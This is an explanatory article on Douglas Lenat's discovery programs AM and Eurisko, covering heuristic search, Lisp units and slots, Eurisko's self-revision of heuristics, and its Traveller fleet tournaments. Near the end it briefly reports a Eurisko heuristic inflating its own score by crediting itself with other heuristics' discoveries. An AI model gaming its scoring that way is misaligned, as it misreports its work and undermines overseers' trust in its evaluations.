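# Lenat's discovery programs AM and Eurisko and their self-modifying heuristics

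## Heuristic search, Lisp and the programs Lenat set out to build

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat (1950–2023) wrote AM and Eurisko in the 1970s and early 1980s. Both were discovery programs, which searched for new concepts and conjectures without a set target. AM, which Lenat finished at Stanford University in 1976 as his doctoral project, started from elementary ideas about sets and reached arithmetic and prime numbers. Its successor, Eurisko, worked in several fields, from number theory to the design of imaginary warships, and could also revise the rules of thumb that guided its work. People still argue about Eurisko mainly because of that ability, since a program that improves its own methods might then use the better methods to improve them again.

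To understand either program, readers need to know what artificial intelligence researchers at the time meant by search, and a little about Lisp, the language Lenat wrote both in.

### Search and rules of thumb

Much early work in artificial intelligence treated problem solving as a search through a space of possibilities. In chess, the possibilities are positions, and each legal move leads from one position to another. In AM, the possibilities were mathematical concepts, and each step either added information to a concept or created a new one.

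The space of possible definitions is too large to search blindly. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1982) estimated its size for the small area of mathematics that AM explored. A definition there had about twenty significant words, each chosen from about 100 concepts, which gives 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, candidates. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would need more than ten trillion times the present age of the universe, and nearly all the definitions it checked would be worthless.

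A heuristic is a rule of thumb that suggests, prunes or judges steps in a search without guaranteeing a result. One of Lenat's heuristics is to take an operation f that combines two things of the same kind, define a new operation g(x) = f(x, x), and study it. If f is multiplication, g is squaring, and if f is addition, g is doubling. With subtraction, g is always zero, and the union of a set with itself is the same set, so in those cases the rule yields a small fact to record rather than a useful new operation. The rule doesn't mention squaring, but it leads from multiplication to squaring in one step, without enumerating anything.

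Lenat also wanted each heuristic to include a condition for when it applies. Without one, "Compose two operations and study the result" (feed the output of one into the other) applies to every pair of operations. With 100 operations there are 10,000 ordered pairs, and each composition is a new operation to compose with the rest. Lenat called a rule like that an explosive. His own version applies only when both operations already have high scores, the outputs of one are largely suitable as inputs to the other, and the two have some further link.

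A search program also has to choose where to go next from a list of places it has not yet explored. If it always takes the newest entry, it follows one line of development as far as it can before trying another (depth-first search). If it always takes the oldest, it spreads out evenly (breadth-first search). AM instead scored the entries and took the one with the highest score.

Lenat (1976) pointed out in *AM*, his doctoral thesis, that deleting a heuristic from AM had the opposite effect to deleting one from a chess program. In a chess program, the rules of the game generate the moves and the heuristics discard most of them, so deleting a heuristic leaves the program with more to search. AM had no list of legal moves. Its heuristics proposed every step, so deleting one left it with less to do. What AM could reach therefore depended on which heuristics Lenat had written, which partly explains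 why he wanted a second program that could write its own.

### Lisp, where programs are lists

Lisp, short for "list processing", is a programming language whose basic object is a list in parentheses. (3 5 7) is a list of three numbers. (PLUS 3 5) is also a list of three items, but Lisp can run it by applying the operation named in the first item to the rest, which returns 8. A full program is a larger list with other lists nested inside it. Lisp functions are "also merely lists", as Lenat put it in the glossary of his thesis, so a program can use the same tools it uses on a list of numbers to take a function apart, change a piece and put it back together, and then run the result.

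A predicate is a function that returns only true or false, which Lisp writes as T and NIL. A predicate can define a concept, because anything that passes the test is an example of the concept. AM's test for prime numbers computed the set of a number's divisors and checked whether that set had exactly two members. For 7, the divisors are 1 and 7, so the test returns T. For 6, they are 1, 2, 3 and 6, so it returns NIL.

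The thesis also contains a predicate for the equality of two lists, and it shows better than primes do what can happen when a program edits a definition. In words, x and y are equal if

- they are the same single item, or
- they are both empty lists, or
- neither is empty, their first elements are equal, and what remains of each list after the first element is equal too.

The test calls itself. Given (A B) and (A C), it compares A with A, which match, and then compares the remainders, (B) and (C). B doesn't match C, so the test returns NIL.

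Without the requirement that the first elements be equal, the test still walks down both lists in step but ignores their contents. It returns T whenever the two lists run out together, meaning that they have the same length. AM made this mutation (a small mechanical change to a definition), which turned "identical" into "equally long", a concept close to the idea of number. In a separate edit, AM dropped the other requirement instead and got a much less interesting test for whether two lists begin with the same element.

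Lenat later described AM, in *EURISKO* (1983), as essentially an automatic programming system whose basic actions changed pieces of Lisp code like these.

### Units, slots, Worth and the agenda

A test can sort examples from non-examples, but it gives a program no idea what to do with a concept. So Lenat stored each concept as a record with a fixed set of headings, rather like a card in a filing cabinet. In Eurisko the record is a unit and each heading is a slot. AM's headings went by the name of facets, but the principle is the same. This is part of AM's record for prime numbers, as Lenat printed it in 1982:

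| Heading | Contents |
|---|---|
| Definition | Numbers with two divisors |
| Is-a | Class of numbers |
| Generalizations | Positive numbers |
| Specializations | Odd primes, small primes, prime pairs |
| Examples | 2 and 3 (extreme cases); 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 (typical ones) |
| Non-examples | 0 and 1 (extreme cases); 34 and 100 (typical ones) |
| Conjectures | Among others, that every number factors into primes in only one way |
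| Worth | 800 |

Most headings on most records started out blank, and all AM did was fill them in. It filled in a blank when it found an example of a prime number, for instance, or detected a regularity. Occasionally a heuristic also created a new concept, which added a couple of dozen blank headings.

Worth is a score from 0 to 1000 for how valuable a concept has proved. The programmer sets the starting figure and the program adjusts it. In a war game that Eurisko played against itself, for instance, it cut the energy gun's Worth from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that armour could stop the weapon cheaply. The score is an estimate, and its accuracy depends on the heuristics that produce it.

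With a couple of hundred concepts and up to twenty blanks in each, AM had roughly 4,000 possible tasks at any moment, each taking ten or twenty seconds of processor time. Lenat guessed that a human observer would typically find about six of them reasonable. To find those six, AM kept an agenda, a list of proposed tasks ranked by the reasons that heuristics had given for each. One entry shown in the thesis, "fill in examples of Sets", had three reasons attached: there were no known examples of sets (rated 100), an earlier task had failed for lack of them (100), and AM had just been working on a related concept (200).

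A formula turned the ratings R₁, R₂ and so on into a single priority:

√(R₁² + R₂² + …) × [0.2 × Worth(action) + 0.3 × Worth(facet) + 0.5 × Worth(concept)]

For the Sets task the square root comes to about 245. Because of the squaring, four separate reasons rated 100 count for no more than one reason rated 200, so a task could not easily climb the list on a pile of weak excuses. The details seem not to have mattered much, though. Lenat reported that experiments with AM showed the precise form of the formula to be unimportant, and concluded that the apparent intelligence lay in the ratings the heuristics assigned. (The reasons themselves were English sentences. AM could tell whether two of them were the same sentence, and could do nothing else with them.)

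A task's priority also limited how much processor time and memory AM could use on it. The Sets task, with a priority of 300, might get 20 seconds of processor time and 200 cells of memory, after which AM would drop it and take the next task from the top of the list. AM had no goal that would end this loop when achieved. Lenat wrote that AM would go on forever, and added in a footnote that "forever" meant a couple of hours of processor time.

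### From Beings to a program without a target

Lenat took degrees in mathematics and physics at the University of Pennsylvania and went to Stanford in 1972. Before turning to discovery, he worked there on automatic programming, the attempt to build software that writes a program from a description of the task. The journalist George Johnson, who interviewed him about this period, describes the method then in favour in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984). Researchers stated the task as a theorem in formal logic and had the computer search for a proof, from which they could derive a plan. The number of ways to combine axioms grew so fast that this worked only for very small problems.

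Lenat tried imitating a meeting instead. Lenat (1975) recounts in *BEINGS* that he wrote out by hand the script of a long discussion in which 87 imaginary specialists wrote a program together. They included a psychologist, a coder and a messenger who ran back and forth to the client. He then built a system of 100 small modules, called Beings, to take the specialists' roles. Every Being had the same 29 headings, each holding its answer to a standard question, such as what it did, what information it needed or when it should take control. AM's facets descend directly from these headings. When a Being needed something, it broadcast a request, and any Being that recognised the request could take it up.

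The Beings had to write a program much like one that Patrick Winston had written for his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which learned from labelled examples what counts as, say, an arch made of blocks. They produced it using an hour of processor time and a five-hour, 300-page dialogue with a human user. Their program was 30 pages long, compared with six for the version Lenat had written by hand.

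But the Beings had only the knowledge the script required. Of the 2,900 possible answers (100 Beings, 29 questions), Lenat had filled in about 40 percent, and the target program needed 30 percent. Wherever the specialists in the script had made a choice, the knowledge for the alternative was missing, so a real user had to make almost the same choices in almost the same words. Nine years later, Lenat told Johnson the system had been great "except it couldn't do anything else".

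That is a little harsher than the record supports. According to the 1975 paper, the system wrote two more programs, one that inferred grammatical rules from examples and one that kept simple records. About half of the original Beings took part in all three. But Lenat had to add four new Beings for the grammar program and two for the record-keeper, and only someone who knew the system well could get it to produce either program. It would be fairer to say that the system could produce nothing else without more work by hand, which is enough for his argument.

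The lesson he drew seems to have shifted too. In 1975 Lenat put most of the blame on communication with the user, and he proposed number theory as the next subject partly because it would avoid the complexities of natural language. In his thesis a year later, he repeated that reason and added that he had been looking for a field whose activities had no specific goal. By 1984 he saw having a goal as the main problem, telling Johnson that "knowing where you want to go, makes it too easy to get there". A builder who knows the destination can supply exactly the knowledge that leads to it, so success shows very little about the method.

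*The Nature of Heuristics* makes the point more generally. From prime numbers, one can work back to divisors, then to multiplication, then to addition, by asking at each step what simpler idea could have led there. Each step backwards is fairly easy to find. In the other direction, several heuristics apply to addition at once, often in more than one way, and almost none of the resulting paths end at primes. Lenat thought this was why discoveries look obvious afterwards.

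Lenat designed AM to work forwards from 115 simple concepts and about 250 heuristics, which were supposed to be what a researcher in elementary mathematics could reasonably know. He planned to start it and leave it alone, and he considered it unfair to include any heuristic that could guide the program in only one situation. Because AM had no target, it had no measure of success. Lenat wrote that it would have been acceptable if the program had never found numbers and had only developed ideas in set theory. Somebody would have to judge whether the output was any good and whether the heuristics had been as general as he intended.

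### Chronology

Lenat dated the conception of Eurisko to 1976, and he was already working on it when Stanford accepted his AM thesis that year. The source code for both programs then stayed out of public view for decades. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the programmer White_Flame reports finding it in SAILDART, an online archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, where a password had protected it until Lenat's death.

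| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1975 | Lenat publishes the Beings paper |
| 1976 | Lenat completes the AM thesis (July) and begins Eurisko |
| July 1981 | Lenat enters a fleet designed with Eurisko in the national tournament of Traveller, a space war game, and wins |
| 1982 | Lenat and Eurisko win again, under changed rules |
| 1982–83 | The journal *Artificial Intelligence* publishes Lenat's "Nature of Heuristics" papers |
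| 1984 | Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna criticise the AM work in print, and Lenat and John Seely Brown reply |
| 1984 | Lenat starts Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge |
| 31 August 2023 | Lenat dies, aged 72 |
| 24 November 2023 | White_Flame finds the source code of AM and Eurisko |

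## How Eurisko stored heuristics as data and revised them

AM could invent new concepts but not new heuristics. When its work moved from sets to numbers, it had to keep using the heuristics Lenat had written for sets, which suited the new subject less and less well. In the spring of 1977, as Lenat was settling the design of a successor, he and his Carnegie Mellon colleague Gregory Harris wrote *Designing a Rule System That Searches for Scientific Discoveries*, which attributed AM's main limitation to the form of its rules. Each rule was a block of Lisp code structured however the programmer liked, so in practice no rule could examine another.

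A Lisp program can take apart any Lisp function, but if a heuristic is written as a page of code, this doesn't show which lines test whether the heuristic applies and which carry out its action. It also doesn't show how long the heuristic usually takes to run or whether it has ever produced a result.

Two of AM's rules show why a program needs to be able to read its own heuristics. One was that if a very interesting concept came from generalising an earlier one, AM should generalise both further. The other was that if a dead end came from specialising an earlier concept, AM should put less effort into specialising either. A broader rule covers both cases: if a concept turns out very good, the program should give more attention to concepts made by similar means, and if it turns out very bad, less. The broad rule is slow because the program has to search for what counts as "similar means" every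 time. Ideally, each use would produce a quick, specialised rule for the next time the same situation came up, but the program can write that rule only if it can read the broad one.

Lenat and Harris wanted the new program to treat its rules as data. They also wanted it to represent its own data structures and policy for running rules as concepts, so that it could study and improve those too, "thereby improving itself".

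### A heuristic as a unit

In Eurisko a heuristic was a unit, the same kind of record that held prime numbers or energy guns. Lenat printed one such unit in 1982, under the name Generalize-rare-predicate. These are its main slots, slightly reworded:

| Slot | Contents |
|---|---|
| English | If a predicate is rarely true, then create generalisations of it |
| IfPotentiallyRelevant | A task on some predicate P has just finished, and the program is about to go back to an agenda |
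| IfTrulyRelevant | P returns true less than 5 percent as often as the average predicate |
| IfResourcesAvailable | At least 10 seconds of processor time and 300 memory cells |
| ThenAddTaskToAgenda | Fill in the Generalizations slot of P |
| ThenConjecture | P is less interesting than expected; its generalisations may be better and its specialisations very bad |
| ThenModifySlots | Cut the Worth of P by 10 percent and of its specialisations by 50 percent; raise the Worth of its generalisations by 20 percent |
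| Generalizations | Modify-predicate, Generalize-concept |
| Examples | Good: set equality into "same length". Bad: set equality into "same first element" |
| Worth | 600 |
| Origin | Specialisation of Modify-predicate, 1 June 1978, 11:30 |
| History | 3 good conjectures and 1 bad; 2 good tasks and no bad ones; on average 9.4 seconds and 200 cells |

The If slots hold the conditions and the Then slots hold the actions. Eurisko tried the conditions in stages. IfPotentiallyRelevant was a quick filter, and only a heuristic that passed it went on to the slower test in IfTrulyRelevant. The remaining slots don't make the heuristic do anything. They describe it, and they give other heuristics something to work on. (The two entries under Examples are AM's two edits to the equality test.)

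Many units also had a slot called MyCreator, which held the name of the person who had typed the unit in or, if Eurisko had made the unit, the name of the heuristic responsible. The prefix "My" marked facts about the unit itself rather than the thing it represented. A slot called Creator on the energy gun's unit, for example, would name the inventor of the gun. The unit also had a Worth score for how useful the gun was on a ship and a MyWorth score for how useful the unit had been to Eurisko. MyWorth fell from 500 to 400 after attempts to draw analogies between the gun and other weapons failed.

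Eurisko still needed code that it could run, but nobody had to write that code out in one piece. When the program asked for a heuristic's compiled code and found the slot empty, it looked up the definition of that slot, which said to compile the uncompiled version. If that was missing too, its definition said to join the condition part to the action part, and the condition part's definition said to gather all the separate If slots. The chain ended at slots whose contents Eurisko had actually stored. It then kept the assembled code for next time, and if an entry such as IfTrulyRelevant changed, it updated everything that depended on it. To revise a heuristic, therefore, Eurisko only had to change one short entry. (Short entries also survived mutation much better than long blocks of code, which Lenat and John Seely Brown later made central to their explanation of both programs.)

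### Slots as units, and RLL

The slots had units of their own. The unit for IsA, the slot that lists the classes something belongs to, included these entries:

- FilledWithA: a set, each member of which must be a unit representing a set.
- Inverse: Examples. If Eurisko adds "prime number" to the IsA slot of 7, it also adds 7 to the Examples slot of "prime number".
- MakesSenseFor: anything. Other slots are fussier, since only a concept with a procedure attached can have a domain and a range.
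- Cache: always, meaning that the program should store the answer and not work it out afresh each time.
- Worth: 600.

Because a slot was a unit, Eurisko could make a new one in the same way that it made any other concept. In its work on chip design, the slot called Parts became overcrowded, as new devices had dozens and sometimes hundreds of parts. When a slot had, on average, three times as many entries as slots in general, one heuristic proposed a task to split it. When that task reached the top of the agenda, a second heuristic suggested ways to group the entries, such as by how the program had defined them, what it used them for or their format. Grouping by format worked, and Eurisko then stored each device's parts in separate slots for gates, doped regions and so on, instead of in a single list. Any heuristic that dealt with Parts could then have specialised versions for the new slots.

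Having many kinds of slots also made it possible to write a whole heuristic as a single word. In Lenat's example, the slot DefinedUsing lists the concepts used to define a given concept, and GoodConjecUnits lists the concepts with which it has shared worthwhile conjectures. In the units for primes and several other concepts, everything in DefinedUsing also appeared in GoodConjecUnits. A heuristic that looked for such overlaps led Eurisko to conclude that DefinedUsing was a special case of GoodConjecUnits. Eurisko recorded this by adding one name to one list and noting that the entry was a guess.

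The result was a new rule: when you define a concept in terms of Y, look for conjectures that connect it with Y. Lenat thought AM had badly needed a rule like this. AM reached primes through divisors, so it should have rated the theorem that every number factors into primes in only one way as more promising than Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Factoring is related to division, while Goldbach's conjecture is about addition, and AM had no way to take that difference into account.

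Another heuristic then created a slot for the relations among the entries in GoodConjecUnits. "Inverse" and "composition" kept appearing there, so Eurisko began to predict them. When it defined the middle class in terms of income, it looked for conjectures that also involved spending and earned interest, and it found that the middle class spends all its income. When Lenat removed the heuristic that had created the slot, Eurisko never found that conjecture. This is a decent test of whether the chain of new slots and rules contributed to the result, but not of discovery, because Lenat had primed the program with what he called "very caricatured data" about American incomes and spending.

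Eurisko was built on RLL ("Representation Language Language"), which Lenat developed with Harris and Russell Greiner. A representation language is the notation in which a program stores its knowledge, together with the procedures for storing and retrieving it. RLL was a language for building such languages. Greiner and Lenat (1980) presented it in *A Representation Language Language* at the first conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. *RLL-1* (Greiner, 1980), a longer Stanford report from that October, listed "self-description" and "self modification" among its keywords.

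RLL kept the heuristics separate from decisions about storage. A heuristic could request all the classes that set union belonged to, directly or indirectly, and the request was the same whether the answer was already in a slot or RLL had to climb several levels of generalisations to collect it. If such requests became very frequent, the program could start storing the answer without any heuristic being rewritten. Requests could also include a reason and a limit on resources. A heuristic sometimes needed a complete and current list of examples, however much computation that took, and sometimes needed only to find out whether any examples existed.

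### Three nested loops

Lenat also used units to build the control structure, which determines what the program runs next. One unit described a general loop that selects something, executes it, and carries out a post-mortem. Three specialised versions of that loop, nested one inside another, ran Eurisko.

Eurisko's outermost loop chose a topic. The program started with eight, among them games, number theory and device physics, and each had its own agenda, whereas AM had a single agenda for everything. Eurisko stayed with a topic for minutes to hours of processor time, and rarely for days. Lenat reasoned that every field has lulls between bursts of discovery, so a researcher who leaves at the first lull will make only superficial discoveries. To file a new task, Eurisko followed the Generalizations links upwards from the task's concept until it reached a topic. From palindromes, one path led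 through numbers to number theory and another through symmetric constructs to aesthetics, so a task about palindromes went on both agendas.

Eurisko could also change its topics. One rule proposed splitting an agenda into about three when it had more than four times as many tasks as the average agenda. In one run, Eurisko split the games agenda into one for the space war game Traveller and one for all other games. Days later, when it had run short of things to try in Traveller, it merged the two again.

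Within a topic, the middle loop took the task with the highest rating and checked whether the reasons for it still held. Lenat assumed that reasons weaken while a task waits but hardly ever get stronger, which saved a lot of checking. Suppose the top task is rated 700 and the next 600. If the check lowers the first to 650, it is still the best choice, and Eurisko can ignore the rest, because checking them would hardly ever raise their ratings. If the check lowers it to 500, Eurisko moves it down the list and checks the task rated 600.

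To execute a task, Eurisko collected the heuristics attached to the concept or to any of its generalisations, then chose how to run them. If time or memory was tight, it checked the slots about resources early. If the task was vital, it might skip those slots altogether. If the user seemed impatient, it ran the actions that printed messages first.

In the post-mortem, Eurisko counted how many heuristics had succeeded and what resources the task had used. It usually put a failed task back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might make it possible. If those new tasks succeeded, the original task gained priority.

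The innermost loop handled one heuristic at a time, and each was supposed to take about a minute. Eurisko tested the heuristic's If slots, ran its Then slots, and recorded the time and memory used and any new units created. Other heuristics used these records to evaluate that heuristic.

Storing the control structure in units let Eurisko give the user a better account of what it was doing and why, use past running times to recognise when it was probably in an infinite loop, and catch badly built heuristics. For example, the quick filter in IfPotentiallyRelevant is pointless if it takes longer than the full test it is meant to avoid. Lenat reported that Eurisko had found and corrected this fault many times in heuristics written by other heuristics.

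### Heuristics applied to heuristics

Lenat saw no reason to keep metarules, which are rules about rules, in a separate class. One of his heuristics was to lower the Worth of f if the results of performing f had always been numerous and worthless. This rule needs f to have a Worth slot and a record of results. Composition of functions has both, and so does a heuristic about drawing diagrams, so the rule could lower the Worth of either.

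Heuristics could also produce new heuristics. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, described one that looked for pairs of slots that could hold the same type of value. For each pair, it wrote a new heuristic for studying the cases where the two values were equal. When it was applied to the unit for functions, it paired the first argument with the second and produced the squaring rule, "define g(x) = f(x, x)". It also paired the argument with the value and produced a rule to look for numbers that a function leaves unchanged (for squaring, 0 and 1).

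These are good rules, but Lenat had already written the first one into AM himself. When he wrote the more general heuristic, he knew at least one useful result it could lead to. He had criticized his work on the Beings for the same reason.

Eurisko's revision of another heuristic, R26, is more convincing. R26 compared two slots of a concept. If the usually duller slot had the more interesting contents, R26 proposed a new version of the concept with those contents moved into the other slot. When Eurisko applied R26 to R26, the usually duller slot was the one that checked whether there was enough time. That check mattered for R26 because it was slow and set off so much further work. Eurisko therefore wrote a second version with the check in the IfPotentiallyRelevant slot, where it came first. Over time the new version gained Worth and the original lost it, until Eurisko archived the original.

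Most attempts failed, and Lenat published the counts for one heuristic, H13. Under H13, if the results of f were only occasionally useful, the program made specialised versions of f. H13 was itself only occasionally useful, so the program applied it to itself and produced 298 variants. Lenat then restarted Eurisko from the beginning but kept the four new heuristics it had rated highest in Worth. One limited specialisation to the slots that define a concept, so that Eurisko no longer produced "new" heuristics by editing only the English description. Another limited it to slots with a high Worth. A third prevented one kind of edit to the conditions of heuristics, and the fourth deleted any new concept whose defining slots matched those of an existing one.

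| Result of applying H13 to itself | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| More specialised and potentially more useful | 2 | 2 |
| Seemed more specialised but was not | 4 | 4 |
| Applied less often and did the same thing | 180 | 9 |
| Too specialised ever to apply | 107 | 20 |
| Wrong and harmful | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 298 | 39 |
| Tasks in the whole run | 500 | 75 |
| Processor time | 34 minutes | 9 minutes |

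This is probably the clearest measurement of Eurisko improving its own work. The program took about a quarter of the time and made about an eighth as many useless variants, but it found two good ones, the same number as before. The gain came entirely from discarding bad candidates sooner. Most of the harmful variants remained, and Lenat could remove them only by writing more heuristics by hand. He also measured the gain on the same problem that had produced the four heuristics, so the figures don't show how much the heuristics would have helped on a different one.

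By 1983 Eurisko had undercut Lenat's view of metarules. "Unfortunately for my philosophy", he wrote, the program had itself defined the class of rules that can work on other rules. It kept the class because these rules consistently took much longer to run on heuristics than on ordinary concepts. This is because the program can test a new kind of number by looking for a few examples, but to test a new heuristic it may have to use the heuristic to create a dozen concepts and then test each of those. The rules in the new class still worked on both heuristics and ordinary concepts.

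### The case of H12

Lenat worked through one case of trial and error in full, involving a heuristic labelled H12 that Eurisko had used many times. A second heuristic was that an operator with many successful uses is worth generalising. Since a heuristic is a kind of operator, the second heuristic applied to H12 and added the task of finding generalisations of H12 to an agenda.

When the task came up, Eurisko had many heuristics for carrying it out. One of them applied because the conditions in H12's IfPotentiallyRelevant slot were joined by AND, which could be changed to OR. Logically, this is a valid generalisation, because "A or B" holds whenever "A and B" does, and in other cases too. Eurisko made the change and saved the result as a new heuristic, H12′.

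The records soon showed that H12′ passed its first test much more often than H12 had, but passed the second test, IfTrulyRelevant, no more often. Suppose, for illustration, that a heuristic is useful only for slow functions. If its filter requires "a function and slow", most concepts fail at once. If the filter requires "a function or slow", every fast function and every slow task gets through, and the full test then has to reject them all. The mutation had damaged the filter without giving the heuristic anything new to do. Nor did the new filter run noticeably faster, which might have made up for the damage.

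Eurisko deleted H12′. It then wrote a few new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake if it had existed earlier:

- Never replace AND by OR in an If slot of a heuristic.
- Never generalise the IfPotentiallyRelevant slot of a heuristic.
- Never change the main connective in a slot.

A single failure isn't enough to show which of these lessons is right. The third would forbid changes to every slot of every unit, most of which had nothing to do with the failure. Eurisko had information that most rules of this sort turn out to be wrong or too extreme, so it tested them all. Each rule had only some chance of being followed when it applied, and the program kept detailed records of how each performed. Eurisko permanently kept the rule against replacing AND by OR and a variant of the rule about IfPotentiallyRelevant. Lenat doesn't say how many trials this took or how the variant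 differed.

Lenat had told a similar story a year earlier, in 1982, with different details. In that version the heuristic was H13, and its first test required that the task be to specialise a concept and that no slot have been chosen yet. Lenat wrote that Eurisko replaced AND with an operation that kept only the first condition. The mutant then applied even when a slot had already been chosen, and it produced too many tasks and worthless concepts until another heuristic detected the excess. Eurisko destroyed the mutant and wrote several preventive rules. One became the third of the four heuristics that Lenat kept for the second run: when modifying the conditions of a heuristic, don't replace AND by anything else.

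These may be two separate episodes, or one that changed in the retelling. H12′ only wasted time, while the mutant of H13 swamped the program. In both, the remedy was to delete the failure and then write a rule that would have prevented it. Eurisko worked out what to forbid, but Lenat added in 1982 that it built the new rule from templates already supplied in the program.

### What Eurisko could change and what it changed well

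Eurisko could revise almost any part of itself, but the results got worse the closer the changes came to the code that ran the program. Scores and records were easy to change, and Eurisko adjusted them constantly.

Eurisko produced many new heuristics, but most were poor. Lenat reported that it had written more than 300 heuristics about heuristics, compared with 25 that people had recently added by hand. The total is a poor measure of quality, since H13 alone produced 298 variants in one run and only two of them looked promising. Generalising heuristics was no more reliable. According to Lenat, a surprising share of Eurisko's attempts produced a heuristic that behaved no differently from the original.

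This seems to have had a deeper cause. Lenat, Herbert Simon and Woody Bledsoe arranged AM's 243 heuristics in a tree twelve levels deep, with the most general at the top. But most of the specific heuristics were no more powerful than the general ones above them, and once the three had removed the redundant ones, fewer than fifty remained, on four levels. If that is typical, making a heuristic slightly more specific will usually produce nothing of value. Lenat called this a severe blow to anyone hoping to create heuristics by specialisation. He thought there were ways round it, since a variant that was no more powerful might still be faster or easier to explain, and heuristics could also come from analogy.

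The heuristics at the top of the tree were weak methods, which are general enough to work in almost any field. Examples are generate-and-test (produce candidates and check each one) and hill climbing (keep making small changes that improve the score). Eurisko could run them, but Lenat reported that few had ever produced a useful result, so their Worth was fairly low. Finding a specific heuristic for a new situation was usually more efficient than spending the extra time on a general one.

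Eurisko rarely created new kinds of slot, though Lenat considered this one of the most important things it could do in the long run. Its record here is better, perhaps because the task was narrow. Splitting an overcrowded list is much easier than inventing a new way to represent knowledge.

The program could also edit some of its own Lisp code, because about half of its functions had units describing them. For instance, it found that the Lisp test EQ is a stricter version of EQUAL. EQ checks whether two expressions refer to the same object in memory, and EQUAL checks whether their contents match, so two separate copies of the list (A B) pass EQUAL and fail EQ. Eurisko went through its code and swapped one for the other. Most swaps from EQUAL to EQ caused bugs, and most in the other direction achieved nothing, but occasionally one improved the program. Lenat noted that edits to a function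 succeeded only when the function was itself stored as a unit, in small pieces whose purpose and usual form were recorded.

Lenat stopped Eurisko from modifying one small area of its code after a heuristic raised its own score by crediting itself with other heuristics' discoveries. Eurisko could still rewrite its control structure, which Lenat had stored in units for that purpose, much as he and Harris had proposed in 1977. In 1983, Lenat reported that these rewrites had "always resulted in bugs", which he attributed to the program's inadequate knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

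According to the same paper, Eurisko sometimes assembled a new procedure for applying heuristics to a task, which sounds like a successful change to its control code. Most likely, Eurisko built those procedures from parts and guidelines that Lenat had supplied, whereas rewriting the loops meant changing code that everything else depended on. The working loops in 1983 were the ones Lenat had designed.

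## The Traveller fleet tournaments of 1981 and 1982

Eurisko is best known for the fleets of spaceships Lenat designed with it, which won the *Trillion Credit Squadron* tournament at Origins, an American games convention, in July 1981 and again in July 1982. Game Designers' Workshop published *Trillion Credit Squadron* in 1981 for players of Traveller, its science-fiction role-playing game, who wanted battles between whole fleets. Each player designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, with each credit worth roughly a dollar.

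When Eurisko worked on mathematics, Lenat or the program itself evaluated its results. At Origins, the publisher wrote the rules and the opponents were trying to win, so the two victories don't depend on Lenat's opinion of them. Eurisko's share of the credit is harder to determine, because nearly everything known about how it designed the fleets comes from Lenat.

### The contest

Each tournament had six single-elimination rounds. The rules filled three books, about 200 pages in all. According to Lenat, a player first designed individual ships, trading armour against agility, fuel and weapons, and then combined them into a fleet that met further conditions. Ships holding at least a tenth of the fleet's fuel, for instance, had to be able to refuel and process fuel. Traveller players later tried to reconstruct the event, including Pete in the online discussion *Eurisko and TCS*. One participant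 there quotes the rulebook's other conditions for 1981, which included a ceiling on technology, a limit of 200 pilots and a minimum range for interstellar jumps.

A ship had about 50 parameters with around ten possible values each, which gives around 10⁵⁰ possible ships, and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships. The publisher had used linear programming, a method for dividing a budget among options whose costs and benefits add up in proportion to how much of each is chosen. This produced a fleet of about twenty giant ships, and most entrants brought something similar. The method may have missed better fleets because the game had many thresholds. For example, some weapons could not damage a ship whose armour was above a certain thickness.

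Once the battle began, players had few decisions to make. Each put some ships in a battle line, where they could shoot and be shot at, and kept the others in reserve. Lenat chose the game partly because he considered most battles tactically trivial, with the result depending on the two fleets' designs, and partly because few people had explored it. Most designers applied rules that work for real navies, which led them to the sort of fleet the publisher expected.

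According to Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's reconstruction, three national tournaments took place in 1981, each with a different winner, and no play-off followed. Lenat was therefore a little generous when he wrote that Eurisko's win that year made it the top-ranked player in the United States.

### Designing fleets by simulated battle

Nobody connected with Eurisko had played the game or watched anyone play it. Lenat was still typing in the rules a month before the tournament. On the afternoon of 4 June 1981, he created the unit for the energy gun by editing the unit for the nuclear missile. Fourteen minutes later he created a separate unit for the gun's chances of hitting.

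Lenat added 146 units by hand, each about half a page long. Most described ships, weapons and kinds of damage, and a few covered general ideas such as a two-person game. He later added tic-tac-toe and Go to check that these few were general. He also wrote three heuristics for managing simulated battles. They checked whether a battle had ended, predicted the winner if one side's advantage kept growing, and declared a draw if neither side's strength had changed for several rounds.

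The unit for playing a fleet battle had no examples, so one of Eurisko's general heuristics proposed a task to find some. Lenat selected games as the current topic by pointing at it with a cursor. To produce an example, the program had to design fleets and simulate a battle between them, which took 2 to 30 minutes.

Lenat designed the first fleet. It had twenty large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armoured, with some small weapons and a spinal mount, a gun so large that a ship can carry only one. Eurisko mutated this fleet by changing the number of ships, their size or their weapons, and used the rules of the game to discard illegal designs before simulating them.

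The mutations were random at first. After each battle, Eurisko listed the differences between the two fleets and wrote several general rules, any one of which would have favoured the winner. If, for example, the winner had more ships and thicker armour, the lesson might be to buy more ships, to buy more armour, or both. Eurisko tested the rules against its records of earlier battles. If more than one passed, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight.

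Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Eurisko then kept all the rules involved, but at a lower Worth, and tried a very different design.

Surviving rules limited later mutations, so the search narrowed over time. The fleets acquired more ships, and the ships became smaller, slower and more heavily armoured. Eurisko wrongly attributed the energy gun's weakness to its inability to hit anything at long range, when the real problem was armour. It concluded that a weapon useless at one range is probably not worth buying in quantity, which Lenat thought was a good rule anyway.

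### The fleet of 96 ships

A Traveller magazine printed the winning fleet. *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, a 1995 mailing-list discussion among Munn, Clark and others, gives the details. Clark says the magazine called the fleet "most unique" but did not mention a computer. Agility is a ship's ability to dodge. The roles in this table are partly players' guesses.

| Class | Ships | Tons | Agility | Apparent role |
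|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 2 | Main battle line, with many small missile weapons |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 4 | Probably a tender for other ships |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 0 | Carried a large meson gun |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 0 | Carried a particle accelerator for hitting small, agile ships |
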